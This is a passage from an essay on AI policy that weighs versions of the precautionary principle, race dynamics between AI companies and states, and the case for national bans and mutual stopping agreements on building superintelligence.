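The Rio version of the precautionary principle, its best-known form, doesn't determine whether superintelligence should be built. A government could follow it by banning superintelligence, capping computing power or paying for more evaluators.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the stronger versions of the precautionary principle, which make the proposer prove that an action is safe, can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Nobody can show that going without superintelligence is safe, because a pandemic might kill millions of people whom a superintelligence could have saved. Someone who applied the principle only to building it would be ignoring the risks of not building it.

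In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew on John Rawls to defend a narrower version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when three conditions hold: they have no reliable probabilities, the alternatives include an outcome they can't accept, and they care relatively little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.

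Superintelligence seems to meet the first two conditions, since experts' estimates differ enormously and extinction is among the possible outcomes. Bostrom and Aguirre disagree about the third. Existing people care a great deal about the extra gain if they will die of old age unless someone builds a superintelligence, but they have much less reason to gamble if tools could provide most of the same medicine a decade or two later. Research on what tools can achieve would therefore help people decide whether the principle applies.

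Gardiner's version also assumes that the cautious option guarantees something. An enforceable worldwide ban would guarantee that nobody died because of a superintelligence, but a single company can't guarantee this by abstaining, because another company may build one.

Waiting too long is still easier to correct than building too soon. If humanity waits too long, people it could have saved will die, and nothing can compensate them. But the survivors can change their minds and build the system. If humanity builds it too soon, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake. This is a good reason to accept some harm from delay, though not an unlimited amount.

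### Abstaining while others continue

Amodei thinks that if careful developers stopped, authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He has also argued that a slowdown should not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed his proposal at first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

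A careful company may raise or lower the risk by taking part, depending on how its rivals respond. Suppose there would be a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it won and a 20 per cent chance if a rival won. If it abstains, the risk is 20 per cent. If it joins and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the risk falls to about 17 per cent, provided the rivals behave as before. But an extra competitor can make the others less careful, as the racing model showed. If the rivals' risk rises to 30 per cent, the total rises to about 23 per cent, so joining makes things worse. If the rivals' risk rises to 25 per cent, joining leaves the total unchanged.

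Anthropic's strategy is to lead the industry so that others copy its safety practices. In his reply to Amodei's second essay, thezvi objects that the others copy the racing too. Amodei acknowledges the tension and answers that rivals do adopt good practices when they lose recruits for lacking them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. A company should also be suspicious of its own estimate of 10 per cent because, as Aguirre observes, every participant in the race believes it would be the best steward of the technology.

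*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques could then increase the danger, because such actors might launch a system they would otherwise consider too risky for themselves.

States face a similar choice. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, lists the ways a race between them could end. They could agree to stop, be stopped by an outside force, or destroy one another's ability to race. One could win and prevent the others from continuing, or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre doubts that one side could win peacefully, because nuclear-armed rivals would see it coming and attack first.

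Much depends on whether governments believe that anyone could control a superintelligence. A government that thinks it could do so may want to build one whatever its rivals do, which would put any agreement under constant strain. If all governments think that nobody could, each is better off abstaining as long as the others do, and the main problem is trust. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that states are in the second situation, because none gains from a system that would strip every state of its sovereignty. It recommends that Britain prohibit superintelligence at home and then recruit other countries.

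A British ban on building superintelligence could be prudent if Britain gave up little and the ban made an international agreement more likely, even though the ban alone would do little to prevent an American or Chinese system. It could also be prudent for a company to promise to stop when its main rivals do, since the promise would not put it behind them. The company would need a way to check that they had stopped, and inspections are easier to arrange before anyone is close to finishing.
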